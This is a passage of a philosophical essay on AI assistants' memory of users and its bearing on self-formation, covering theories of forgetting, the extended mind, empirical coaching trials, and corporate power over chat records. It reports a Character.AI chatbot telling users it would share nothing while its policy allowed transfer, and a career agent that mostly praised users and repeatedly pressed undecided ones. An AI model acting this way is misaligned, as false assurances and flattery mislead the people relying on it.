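The assistant itself might still need to forget a user's past for the user to change. Amy Chivavibul, in *To grow, we must forget… but now AI remembers everything*, asks readers to imagine a best friend called Mary with a perfect memory. At first Mary is delightful, because she knows your favourite dishes and books your favourite Italian restaurant. Then you suggest a new sushi place, and she reminds you that last year you said sushi wasn't really your thing. After enough evenings like this, your world has shrunk to what you liked before. Chivavibul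 thinks ChatGPT's memory could do the same, although she describes it as recalling everything a user has ever shared, which OpenAI's help page contradicts.

Mary treats a year-old preference as a current fact and uses it to overrule a new wish. A friend who remembered the remark about sushi but booked the table anyway would be good company. In the terms of machine memory, Mary's mistake is in reuse, and a company could correct the same fault in an assistant without deleting anything.

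Software can also use a memory without mentioning it. An assistant might never refer to the teacher's crisis of faith and still leave a church retreat off a list of holiday ideas because of it. A tactful friend might do much the same, but the teacher could ask her why, and she would probably know. To replace forgetting, restraint has to cover this unmentioned use too, and users can rarely check that it does.

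### Forgetting one's own past

In the opening chapter of *Delete*, Mayer-Schönberger asks whether perfect remembering might make us as unforgiving to ourselves as to others. According to Blanchette, he argues that people can generalise beyond particular events only because they forget most of the detail. Someone who can always call up a full account of the past may find it harder to decide and act in the present.

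Jacquelyn Burkell (2016), in *Remembering Me*, applies this idea to narrative identity, the view that a person's identity consists at least partly in the life story they tell and live by. Drawing on the psychologist Martin Conway, she says a good life story has coherence, meaning it supports the person's present idea of who they are, and correspondence, meaning it reflects what they remember and what their experiences meant. Ordinary memory helps with both because people return to the memories that fit their self-image, which strengthens both those memories and the self-image, while the rest fade. Burkell adds that the rare people who remember almost every day of their lives have called their memory tyrannical.

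Burkell grants that digital records are not memories, but she calls them an array of potential memories, any of which can remind people of something that no longer matters to who they are. The records can also support stories that the person would reject. Her example is Malte Spitz, a German Green politician who published his archived phone data. The newspaper Zeit Online used the data to make a map showing where he walked, when he slept and which beer gardens he liked. Spitz would no doubt call himself a committed environmentalist, Burkell writes, but a critic could use a few wasteful trips to portray him very differently. Someone reading the data decades later could also judge him by standards that nobody held at the time.

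Mireille Hildebrandt, who calls the self incomputable, welcomes the fact that the same data can be read in many ways, whereas Burkell sees this as a threat to the integrity of a person's life story. But both want the person to have the main say in which reading to accept, and both fear that someone else will choose for them.

Burkell says explicitly that the harm arises because people need the unimportant parts of their past to fade, not because they are exposed. Her argument therefore applies to a private assistant much more directly than the argument about second chances does, but only if something in the record gets back to the user. A record that stays on a company's servers doesn't change how fast the teacher forgets. A diary reminds him of nothing until he opens it, and Burkell points out that diaries were always selective, both in what people wrote down and in what survived. An assistant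 holds far more and can bring it up unasked. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, imagine a software financial adviser that reminds a user of her regret over last January's impulsive purchases and suggests going back to a budgeting rule. They accept that this could help her. But it also makes the software the authority on what happened, when she may since have decided that the purchases were the first things she had bought for herself in years.

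In an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, people carry implants that record everything they see and hear, and a husband replays a dinner party again and again to test his suspicions about his wife. Marleen Postma (2016) finds two dangers in the episode, pernicious surveillance and pernicious memory. The husband can obsess over his own recordings without anyone else watching him. But his suspicions turn out to be correct, and viewers may disagree about whether he would have been better off forgetting.

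Burkell's account is also open to an objection about responsibility. If people keep the memories that flatter them, a father who shouted at his children through one bad year may come to remember himself as patient. His story is coherent, but his children know it is false, and he can't resolve to do better if he no longer believes he shouted. Jeffrey Blustein's *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008) treats remembering as a moral matter and discusses responsibility for one's own past. Taking responsibility for an act means counting it as one's own, which is hard to do after forgetting it.

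Nietzsche would concede the point, since he says that the active person is unjust towards what lies behind him. He thinks this injustice is justified, though the father's children might disagree. Burkell could give a milder reply, because she defends forgetting only what is unimportant and irrelevant, but the father would then have to judge what is irrelevant, and he is hardly neutral. A stronger reply is that responsibility has never required a transcript. The father needs to know that he shouted and what it did to his children, not exactly what he said on forty separate evenings. His children can remind him of the shouting and its effects, and a log that only he can open would not help them do so.

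The objection also doesn't apply to most of what self-formation involves. The Sunday school teacher wronged nobody by doubting for six months, so he isn't evading a duty by forgetting the details. The same is true of someone who forgets an abandoned ambition or a former taste in music. People have a duty to keep some memory of the harm they have done, but that doesn't mean they have to remember every idea they tried out.

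Another objection is that fading memories may contribute less to change than reinterpretation does. Many people change while remembering their former lives vividly. Recovering alcoholics count the days since their last drink, and converts tell the story of their unbelief for decades. Nietzsche's plastic force and critical history both work on a past that the person still knows. If people change mainly by retelling their past, a record of it need not prevent them from changing, and it might give them better material.

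Burkell seems to accept part of this. "We need to gloss, forget, emphasise," she told Western News (2017), so forgetting is only one of the three things she thinks we need. But glossing is easier when the details have blurred, and a record can contradict the retelling word for word. Burkell quotes the computer scientist Kieron O'Hara's warning that people will face the truth and nothing but the truth, though probably not the whole truth. The teacher might remember February as the month he began to search. The chats might show him writing that religion is a fraud, without showing that he was arguing the atheist's side for an evening to find out how it felt. The contradiction helps him if he has been telling everyone that he never doubted, but it may only mislead him if his later understanding is better than anything he typed at the time. So people can probably keep most of their past and still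 change, but they need to be able to revise what it means without anyone treating an old sentence as decisive.

### A record that nobody reads

Keeping a full record of one's life might change a person even if the record never leaks and the person never looks at it again. Anita Allen's *Dredging Up the Past* (2008) considers lifelogs, comprehensive archives of a person's everyday conversations, actions and experiences. Allen writes that a lifelog kept for private use looks as innocent as home movies. But she suspects that keeping one could make people self-absorbed, because they would constantly be producing a multimedia presentation about themselves, and that it might lead them to overvalue details they would otherwise let pass.

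Lifelogging is an imperfect comparison for an AI assistant. Lifeloggers set out to document themselves, whereas the ChatGPT users whom Dash and colleagues studied had seldom asked it to save the memories it kept. Someone who asks for a recipe isn't trying to record who they are, even if the software later adds the recipe to a profile of them.

Burkell cites Allen's broader claim that the mere existence of so many potential memories may make it harder to move on. Dorri and Zwick extend the claim to AI, suggesting that a user who thinks "this AI will remember everything I say or do forever" may hold back, or rely on the AI more, even if the company never exploits the data it holds. They present this as theory for others to test and offer no measurements.

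The burden they describe overlaps with the fear of being watched but can exist without it. The teacher might trust the company completely and still dislike knowing that a full record of his February exists. People sometimes burn old letters and diaries that nobody else was going to read, so the feeling is real for some of them. Others keep such papers in the attic for forty years without thinking about them.

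Blanchette offers a reason to expect the second reaction. He objects that Mayer-Schönberger, like lifelogging enthusiasts, treats keeping a record as the same thing as remembering. People also make records to put something behind them, and a memorial can let everyone stop thinking about an event because it is now recorded in stone. By the same logic, the teacher may have got his doubts out of his head by typing them. Blanchette adds that digital archives are far from perfect, since file formats become obsolete, drives fail and much is never recorded. That is less comforting for the user of an assistant, because a company now looks after the storage and he can't count on losing anything by accident.

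Of the three claims, this one applies most directly to an assistant that only its user talks to, and it is also the most speculative. Better rules for reuse would not answer it, because an assistant that never mentioned February again would still have it on file. The burden would go away only if the record were deleted and the user believed it was gone. The claim also depends entirely on what the user knows. Someone who has never thought about the memory settings does not feel this burden, but might start to after opening the page where the company lists what it has kept in order to be transparent.

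## The case that a full record helps people form themselves

Someone who looks at what a company has stored about them may also be glad of the record. The woman who asked about divinity schools, for example, might dismiss her interest as a passing mood if her chat history did not show that she had asked the same questions every spring for six years.

People who defend a full record start from cases like hers. They can agree with many critics that people form themselves partly by telling a story about their lives, and add that a fuller record helps people tell it better. Some philosophers go further and argue that a record can become part of the person who uses it.

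### The archive and the biographer

The philosopher Marya Schechtman's version of narrative identity suits this position well. She was responding to a theory, going back to John Locke, that a woman of fifty is the same person as a girl of ten if she can remember the girl's experiences. As Richard Heersmink (2016) explains in *Distributed selves*, Schechtman objected that memory seldom preserves experiences in this way. People who saw a film last year usually remember going to see it but have forgotten most of its scenes. They condense their experiences into general patterns with a few representative examples, and Schechtman holds that they constitute themselves as persons by coming to understand their lives as a story.

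She compares this to the difference between an archive and a biography. An archive contains all the facts about someone, but a real person emerges only after a biographer looks through them for patterns, exceptions and causes and decides what mattered. Most people are their own biographers, and they keep revising, because a divorce or a new job can change which earlier events seem important. The story has to be consistent with the laws of nature, so it can't put someone in two places at once, and the person must be able to tell the relevant parts of it when the occasion arises. On Heersmink's reading, the story may still contain mistakes about what happened.

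Burkell defends forgetting on the grounds that narrative identity requires condensing a life, which means leaving most of it out. But biographers usually want to see the archive before they decide what to omit. Someone relying only on memory has already lost much of the material, and the loss isn't random if, as Burkell says, people keep returning to the memories that fit their self-image.

### Otto's notebook

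The argument that a record can be part of a mind comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was available in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it as well, since his notebook did the same job. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, although nothing inside his head would have been different.

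Clark and Chalmers don't count every record as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without checking it, can consult it easily, trusts an entry as soon as he reads it, and consciously accepted each entry before he wrote it down. They are unsure only whether the earlier acceptance is necessary, since people might acquire some beliefs subliminally. They also allow that another person could serve the same purpose, so a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. They conclude that "Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system", and that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

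Heersmink combines this argument with Schechtman's. If memory often extends beyond the brain, and memory partly makes up the self, then the self extends beyond the brain. His strongest examples are people with dementia. One research team used photos, letters and home movies to make video biographies with twelve people who had Alzheimer's disease or a milder impairment. Family members saw the videos as a way of preserving the person they loved. Heersmink claims less for people with healthy memories. Whether a record is part of them depends on how often they use it, how easily they can edit it, and whether it captures experiences that fit their story. In another article, *The narrative self, distributed memory, and evocative objects*, he adds that a person's life story directs their future goals and actions. A record that contributes to the story could therefore affect what they do next.

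In *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, Keith Raymond Harris (2020) considers and rejects arguments for extended selves that start from different theories of what makes someone the same person over time. Even if Harris is right, a record could help form a self without being part of it, as a good teacher can, so most of the practical case would survive. But it would be harder to claim that a company that deleted or rewrote the record had damaged the person as well as their property.

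### Writing as work on oneself

In his 1983 essay "Self Writing", the French philosopher Michel Foucault described how educated Greeks and Romans formed themselves with *hupomnemata*, personal notebooks of quotations, examples and reflections. An owner might copy out a passage on anger or grief, reread it, think it over and try to live by it. Foucault stressed that the notebooks were for building a character rather than confessing, and their owners did much of that building by choosing, copying and rereading things worth keeping.

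Foucault also discussed a Christian practice from Athanasius's life of the hermit Antony, who advised monks to write down their actions and thoughts as if they were going to report them to one another. Antony believed the shame of being known would keep them from sinning. He wanted monks to imagine being watched even when they were alone, whereas Benn and Westin thought people needed time unobserved.

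Researchers have since applied Foucault's ideas to software. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, mentions a study of the virtual world Second Life, where users explored gender and intimate relationships through characters they designed. The study treated this as a modern form of the exercises Foucault described, because designing a character made people work at considering who they were.

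Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell, computer scientists at Microsoft, wanted a record that took much less work. In *Total Recall* (2009) they argued that cheap storage would soon let people record their whole lives, and that this would help them learn, work and look after their health. Bell digitised his articles, books, letters, photos, phone calls and home movies, and used software to search them by date or keyword.

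Such a collection is hard to learn from, because its owner first has to think of something to look for. Heersmink notes that these archives often capture more than people can manage. An assistant makes learning from them easier, since the woman could ask it which questions she keeps coming back to.

### How an assistant could help

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, give a mathematical reason for wanting a fuller record:

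*I*(*S*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *H*)

*S* is the user's present state, including goals, commitments and motivation. *H* is the history of what the assistant has observed, and *A* is what it does. *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that an assistant can't fit its actions to a user more closely than its observations allow, however capable the model is. A better model might infer more from questions about divinity schools that a user asked in six different springs, but if the company has deleted the questions from five of those springs, no model can find the pattern.

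The inequality sets a limit but does not guarantee any benefit. Talebirad and colleagues point out that an action can depend closely on someone's state without helping them, and that old observations may become irrelevant as the person changes. They also distinguish a user's immediate approval from the judgement the user would reach on later reflection. An assistant that learns only from immediate approval may get better at pleasing people without helping them more.

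Within that limit, an assistant could find patterns that its user has missed. Talebirad and colleagues suggest it could spot recurring problems, changes in how people spend their time, and a growing gap between their schedules and their stated goals. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, the doctor Grant Blashki (2026) imagines an assistant telling a user that their questions over three months have turned towards stress and sleep, and asking whether they are all right. He finds the possibility of such early warnings exciting, but cautions that they would still be interpretations.

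An assistant could also hold people to aims they chose. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, cite an analysis of 138 experiments in which getting people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, and it was larger when people also reported their progress to others. But software would struggle to tell drifting from a change of mind, because a person's chat history could look the same in both cases. If the woman stops looking at divinity schools, a reminder might help her return to an ambition she has neglected, or it might bother her about one she has outgrown.

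A full record could give people who judge themselves by their worst years evidence that they have changed. A father who used to ask every week how to stop losing his temper can see that he last asked two years ago, though he may only have stopped asking. The record can serve as evidence only if the old entries stay as they were. Heersmink quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's worry that the more memories people store outside themselves, the less freedom they have to define who they are. He replies that people should be able to edit the record. But if the father edits it to suit his present view of himself, he also removes the evidence that he has changed.

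Finally, an assistant could be a confidant for people who lack one. The Sunday school teacher told nobody at home about his doubts, and an assistant that remembered what he said in January could help him in April without making him start again. Professional help is often out of reach. Schimpf and colleagues note, for example, that career coaching works well on average but goes mainly to managers and executives. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) examines a cheaper alternative, a chatbot for university students that kept their conversation history and could follow up on past goals and worries. The researchers analysed the conversations, which can show how students used the coach but can't establish whether it changed them.

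### What the studies measured

Research on AI-supported reflection is growing quickly, but very little of it measures identity or lasting change. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people track, understand or manage their emotions. Of these, 38 appeared in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Twenty-seven had 25 participants or fewer, 17 lasted less than a week, and the participants were mostly young people from universities. Identity is missing from the review partly because it focuses on emotion.

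A few of these tools draw on personal history. Augmentiary is a journal that comments on what people write and links it to their earlier entries. Twenty-five people used it for four weeks while researchers interviewed them about how they made sense of their experiences. MindScape turned data on students' location and activity into journaling prompts. Twenty students used it for eight weeks and filled in weekly surveys. A larger coaching study followed 159 people for three months, but the researchers tracked mental health scores.

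*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results and analyses the transcripts of a randomised trial of career reflection that did measure identity. Over four days, young adults thought about a career goal, an obstacle, a plan and their future selves. Half of the design used a conversation with a GPT-4o agent that could remember earlier sessions, and the other half used a written form covering the same topics in the same order. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with 277 people from a national online sample, 224 of whom completed it.

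Daily surveys suggested that both formats helped. But in the national sample, people who had talked to the agent finished the programme identifying slightly less with their career commitments than those who had used the form (a standardised effect of −0.07). They had also explored their commitments in slightly less depth (−0.08) and had slightly more doubts (0.04). However, they scored a little higher on career flexibility (0.06), and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers (0.13).

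Whether these results count against the agent depends on which part of self-formation is meant. The agent seems to have left people more open to alternatives, which may help them experiment and revise, but less inclined to see a choice as their own. For a 25-year-old who has never questioned the career his parents chose for him, some doubt might help. The trial also can't isolate the effect of memory, because the agent both remembered and conversed, while the form did neither.

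Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 conversation turns and found one behaviour reliably linked to a worse outcome. In the national sample, the agent asked each person to settle on a goal, obstacle, strategy or step about ten times on average. The people it asked most often ended with the most doubt, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. When someone declined to choose, the agent almost always asked again, and the commitments it got the second time were the most weakly worded in the study. The agent asked undecided people more often, so the repeated asking may not have caused their doubt. The finding still matters for anyone designing an assistant to hold people to their aims, because the form asked for each decision only once.

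In a preregistered trial, Schimpf and colleagues randomly assigned 517 employed adults to talk to an AI career coach, complete a written questionnaire on similar topics, or set goals without support. They analysed the 323 who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later. On a seven-point scale of progress towards their goals, people who had talked to the coach averaged 3.45 and those without support averaged 3.02, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. The questionnaire group averaged 3.34, which was not significantly different from the coach group's score. The coach had no long record to draw on, only what people told it about their background in one conversation of about 22 minutes.

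The coach's clearest advantage over the questionnaire was that people felt more accountable for their goals. It did not lead them to pursue goals more for their own reasons, which is the trial's closest measure of owning a commitment. Accountability is an awkward benefit for defenders of a full record because it resembles what Antony wanted from his monks' notebooks, and a user who feels accountable to software for a goal may also feel accountable to it for having doubts.

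The case for a full record mostly concerns people with years of stored history, but none of these studies followed such people. Talebirad and colleagues tested their own prototype for six months, but on only one user.

### Is a stored profile like Otto's notebook?

Otto writes his own notebook entries, whereas an assistant usually decides what to record and how to word it without being asked, as Dash and colleagues found with ChatGPT. A heavy user may still consult an assistant as constantly as Otto consults his notebook, and trust it as readily.

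Blashki writes that at the end of 2025, ChatGPT gave him a summary of his 909 conversations that year, with three recurring themes. He found it uncomfortably accurate, and it bothered him that he had accepted it "without question". Otto can trust his notebook without question because he considered each entry before writing it down, whereas Blashki had not considered the three themes before he read them.

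Clark and Chalmers could reply that earlier acceptance may not be necessary, since the waiter never asks his regular customer to approve what he remembers. But suppose the Sunday school teacher comes to rely on his assistant for everything, including his view of himself. Without the requirement, the line "User is losing his religious faith" might count as one of his own beliefs before he had read it, even though the software had only guessed at it. It seems more natural to say that the assistant had got him wrong. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had added to his notebook, but they don't give a definite answer.

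The notebook comparison fits the chat archive better than the profile. The archive keeps the user's own words, and she can return to them as Otto returns to his entries. But people type many things they don't believe, as the teacher did the evening he argued for atheism. The profile is closer to what Schechtman calls a biography, because the software has already selected and interpreted the facts.

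### Who writes the life story?

Blashki received such a biography without doing any of the work that usually leads to self-knowledge, and he fears that people who get one ready-made will stop doing that work themselves. He argues that people form an identity through this work, and he thinks that without it the self may become thinner and easier to steer. Similarly, a Roman who had a slave choose and copy out the passages for one of the notebooks Foucault describes would have owned the same notebook but missed much of the exercise.

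In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) think this kind of objection portrays users as too passive. They are replying to several writers who say that algorithms displace self-understanding, one of whom calls the result a "collapse of introspection". Longo and Kudina argue that people who ask ChatGPT to describe them also interpret, dispute and edit the description, and share it with others. Blashki is a good example, since his unease about the portrait led him to publish an essay questioning it. But he is an academic who writes about AI, and other users may just enjoy the portrait.

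The evidence on whether people adopt an assistant's words is mixed. Nepal and colleagues cite a study of DiaryMate, a tool that helps people write diary entries sentence by sentence, in which users adopted the model's emotional framing in place of their own. In the national sample of the career trial, however, only two of 6,491 participant turns shared more than a fifth of their wording with what the agent had just written. The agent also very rarely answered a reflective question on someone's behalf. The task may explain the difference, since DiaryMate offered people text to use and the career agent mostly asked them questions.

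Few people work out their life stories entirely alone. Heersmink quotes a long-married couple trying to remember a musical they once saw. Neither can name it at first, but they prompt each other until they arrive at *Desert Song*. Friends point out habits, biographers decide which letters matter, and a therapist might suggest that a quarrel with a manager is really about a father. If these interpretations can help someone form a self, an assistant's might too.

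People can also take over someone else's story. In a study that Heersmink describes, the partners of five people with memory problems each chose 24 pictures from a wearable camera and added narration. One woman was a little annoyed because her partner had picked things that mattered to him but not to her. She could tell whose interests the selection reflected, which is harder to do when software has chosen the pictures.

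A good therapist sometimes disagrees with a client, and friends disagree with one another, so a person usually hears more than one version of who they are. The career agent challenged people much less. In the national sample, it was instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but it raised a doubt of its own in only 1.2% of its turns and gave praise or reassurance in 52%. When the researchers asked participants how the study had changed how they thought about themselves, about two thirds of the answers described no change. GPT-4o is an old model by late-2026 standards, so newer assistants may do better.

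Schechtman's requirement that people be able to tell their own story suggests a way to judge individual cases. Suppose an assistant points out the six springs of questions. If the woman can then explain to her sister what attracts her to the ministry and why she has always held back, she has made the pattern part of her own story, even though software found it. If she can only report that her assistant has described the ministry as her calling, she still has to work out most of that explanation herself.

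## The case that what matters is who controls the record

Suppose the woman who asked about divinity schools keeps six years of her questions on a laptop that nobody else can open. She can search them, have software look for patterns in them, or delete them. Now suppose a company keeps the same questions on its servers, decides what to conclude from them, and uses those conclusions when it answers her. Some writers think the first arrangement is harmless and probably useful, but that the second gives the company power over her.

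People who hold this view can accept most of the case for a full record. They need not share Benn's worry about scrutiny or Burkell's about memories that never fade. But they have to explain how a company's power over the record affects self-formation.

### Memory as a source of power

Dorri and Zwick, who work at a business school in California, have the most detailed theory of this power, which they call memory power asymmetry. It exists when one party to a relationship is far better at recording, retaining, retrieving and integrating their shared history, and can therefore use and interpret that history in ways the other can't. They contrast it with mutual forgetting, in which both people in a human relationship gradually forget their shared history, as they ordinarily do. When two old friends quarrel, each has forgotten most of the details, so neither can use the past much against the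 other. In this theory, unlike in the argument about second chances, it matters that both sides forget roughly equally.

This imbalance also differs from that of a car dealer who hides a fault from the buyer. The user took part in every conversation with the assistant and once knew everything in it. The imbalance develops later and grows with each exchange that the assistant stores and the user forgets.

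Dorri and Zwick divide the advantage into four dimensions: persistence (how long a memory lasts), accuracy (how faithful it is to what happened), accessibility (how easily someone can search for and retrieve it), and integration (how far it connects with memories from other times and subjects). A person's memory may still be more accurate. The Sunday school teacher knows that he was only arguing the atheist's side for an evening, which the log doesn't show. But he can't search his memory by date or line it up with his calendar.

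They then describe four mechanisms that turn the advantage into power. In strategic memory deployment, the company's software chooses which episodes to bring up. In their example, an assistant reminds a user who has stopped exercising that a three-week break made them feel worse last time. The reminder might be kind, but the company could use the same true statement to sell a gym membership. Narrative control is the power to settle what happened. If a customer disputes a refused loan, the provider can cite archived conversations against the customer's unaided memory. Even without a dispute, a summary beginning "You usually respond..." affects how people understand their own past.

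Dependence asymmetry comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory that people have more power over someone who needs something they control, and less if that person can get it elsewhere. Someone whose assistant holds years of their plans and promises can't easily leave it. Vulnerability accumulation means gradually building up a record of a person's fears, temptations and money troubles. Muse's sample note about a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM would belong in that record.

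The paper contains 18 propositions and no data. One predicts that well-being rises as the company's memory advantage goes from low to moderate, then falls beyond some threshold. The paper suggests comparing an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years. But it doesn't say where the threshold is, so a study that found only benefits wouldn't refute the prediction, because it might not have reached the threshold.

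The theory also applies only when people can't reconstruct the history without the assistant's help. ChatGPT users can scroll through their old chats, and Dash and colleagues' 80 donors obtained copies of theirs. The imbalance is therefore smaller for the chats than for the company's inferences. A company can also try different approaches on large numbers of customers to see which ones work, which a user can't do with a downloaded chat history.

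### Power that nobody uses

Dorri and Zwick say the imbalance exists even if a company never exploits it. Philip Pettit, drawing on an old republican tradition in political philosophy, explains why unused power might matter. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. Pettit thinks freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody has this sort of unchecked power over you. He adds that dominated people tend to flatter the powerful and keep out of their way.

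The company that holds the teacher's chats may never have misused them, but it could change its terms, sell the file or start using it to steer him, and he depends on it choosing not to. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have replied to Pettit that unused power reduces freedom only as far as it makes interference likely. If they are right, a company with strong reasons to behave well leaves the teacher almost as free as before, whereas Pettit's view implies that only outside limits on the company would help, even after decades of good behaviour.

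Domination may also have no effect on self-formation. A teacher who knows he depends on the company's goodwill may keep his doubts to himself, but one who never thinks about the company will go on exploring them. On Pettit's view the second teacher has still been wronged, though he is no less able to experiment or revise.

Shoshana Zuboff connects corporate power to self-formation more directly. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) she defends a "right to the future tense", meaning people's claim to imagine, intend, promise and bring about a future. She argues that companies turn records of behaviour into predictions they can sell. Predictions are most reliable when the company helps them come true, so it has a reason to steer people. If an assistant's owner earned a commission on online business degrees, it would profit from turning the woman's vague wish for a change into an application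 for one of those degrees. She might still become someone different, but the company would have secretly influenced who she became.

Cory Doctorow disputes this in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thinks technology companies exaggerate their ability to persuade, and that monopoly does more damage because it leaves people without alternatives. If he is right, a user has more to fear from being unable to leave an assistant than from its nudges.

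### The sale of Character.AI

When Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, went bankrupt in 2026, its users found out how little control they had over their chats. Some of the characters posed as therapists, and one promised two consumer groups testing it that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

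Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and sought to sell all or most of its assets free of other parties' claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The company had updated the policy in July, when it was already looking for a buyer. Meanwhile, its chatbot was telling users who asked that it would share nothing without their explicit permission.

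In November, Character.AI selected an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm incorporated one day earlier. The agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit what it could later do with the data (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The sale depended on a court order transferring the chats without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

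A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The coalition warned that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data and could resell the chats. The files also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, so the buyer would get the company's conclusions about people as well as their words.

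The same firm won the auction in December with an improved bid worth over $32 million. In *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, Faisal (2026) identified the firm's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, and that no data from the accounts of under-18s would transfer. North Carolina's attorney general says the court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). In early December, the judge had not yet approved the deal, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

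If the sale closes, adult users' chats will pass to an owner they didn't choose. The buyer says it will maintain high privacy standards, and nobody has shown that it plans otherwise. A user who values years of conversation may prefer a new owner to a shutdown. Pettit would object that users have to rely on the promise at all. But the case provides no evidence that users experimented less or found it harder to change. Some may have confided in the characters because they believed the software's privacy assurances.

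### Chats in court

Courts can also take decisions about the record away from users. News organisations suing OpenAI over copyright wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for its users. On 5 January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld orders requiring the company to produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March a magistrate judge in the same court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output.

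The judge who upheld the orders for the 20 million logs found that the magistrate judge who issued them had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Removing names does not always hide who is speaking. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that many people don't realise how easily months of detailed chats can identify someone. A random sample probably poses less of this risk than a complete history, because it doesn't keep each person's conversations together.

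Other orders concern named individuals. In February a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Anthropic's Claude (Arshad, *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*, 2026). In December a California judge ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government had sued OpenAI (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

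Courts can demand diaries too. The March order that covered the 88 million logs also made OpenAI hand over parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). But few people write as much in a diary as they type to an assistant, and someone who wants the assistant's records can ask the company for them, whereas they would usually have to ask a diary's writer.

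Companies may say that users agreed to this. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit because the user had accepted terms stating that the company might disclose prompts to third parties, as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Roessler would hardly count this as control, because accepting the terms gives the user no say over who reads a particular chat.

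### Advertising and moving to another assistant

On 16 December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see, though not at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Meta gave the example that someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots. It said it would not base ads on conversations about religion, health, politics and several other sensitive subjects. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and promised that the ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations.

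If the companies keep these promises, the teacher's doubts about God won't bring him ads for atheist books. Meta's list seems to give less protection to a woman's wish to leave her job. Zuboff's argument applies even if the advertiser sees nothing, because a company can keep the profile to itself and sell access to people at a useful moment. Still, the woman can recognise a labelled ad and ignore it, as she does in a magazine. She would find it much harder to notice that a commercial interest had changed the AI's answer.

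Tools for moving memories between assistants seem to return some power to users. Google launched one for Gemini in March 2026. The user copies a prompt into their old assistant, gets a summary of its stored memories, and pastes that summary into Gemini. Gaertner points out that no person wrote the summary in Google's demonstration, because software had assembled it from remarks the user made over months of chats.

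Such a tool makes it easier to leave a company, but it also carries over the old assistant's interpretation of the user. One of the first things the teacher's new assistant receives about him might be "User is losing his religious faith." He can edit the text before pasting it, and that is a good time to reconsider how it describes him. Dorri and Zwick list having to start again with a blank slate as a drawback of switching, but for someone trying to change, it may be the best reason to switch.

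### Loyalty, portability and a locked store

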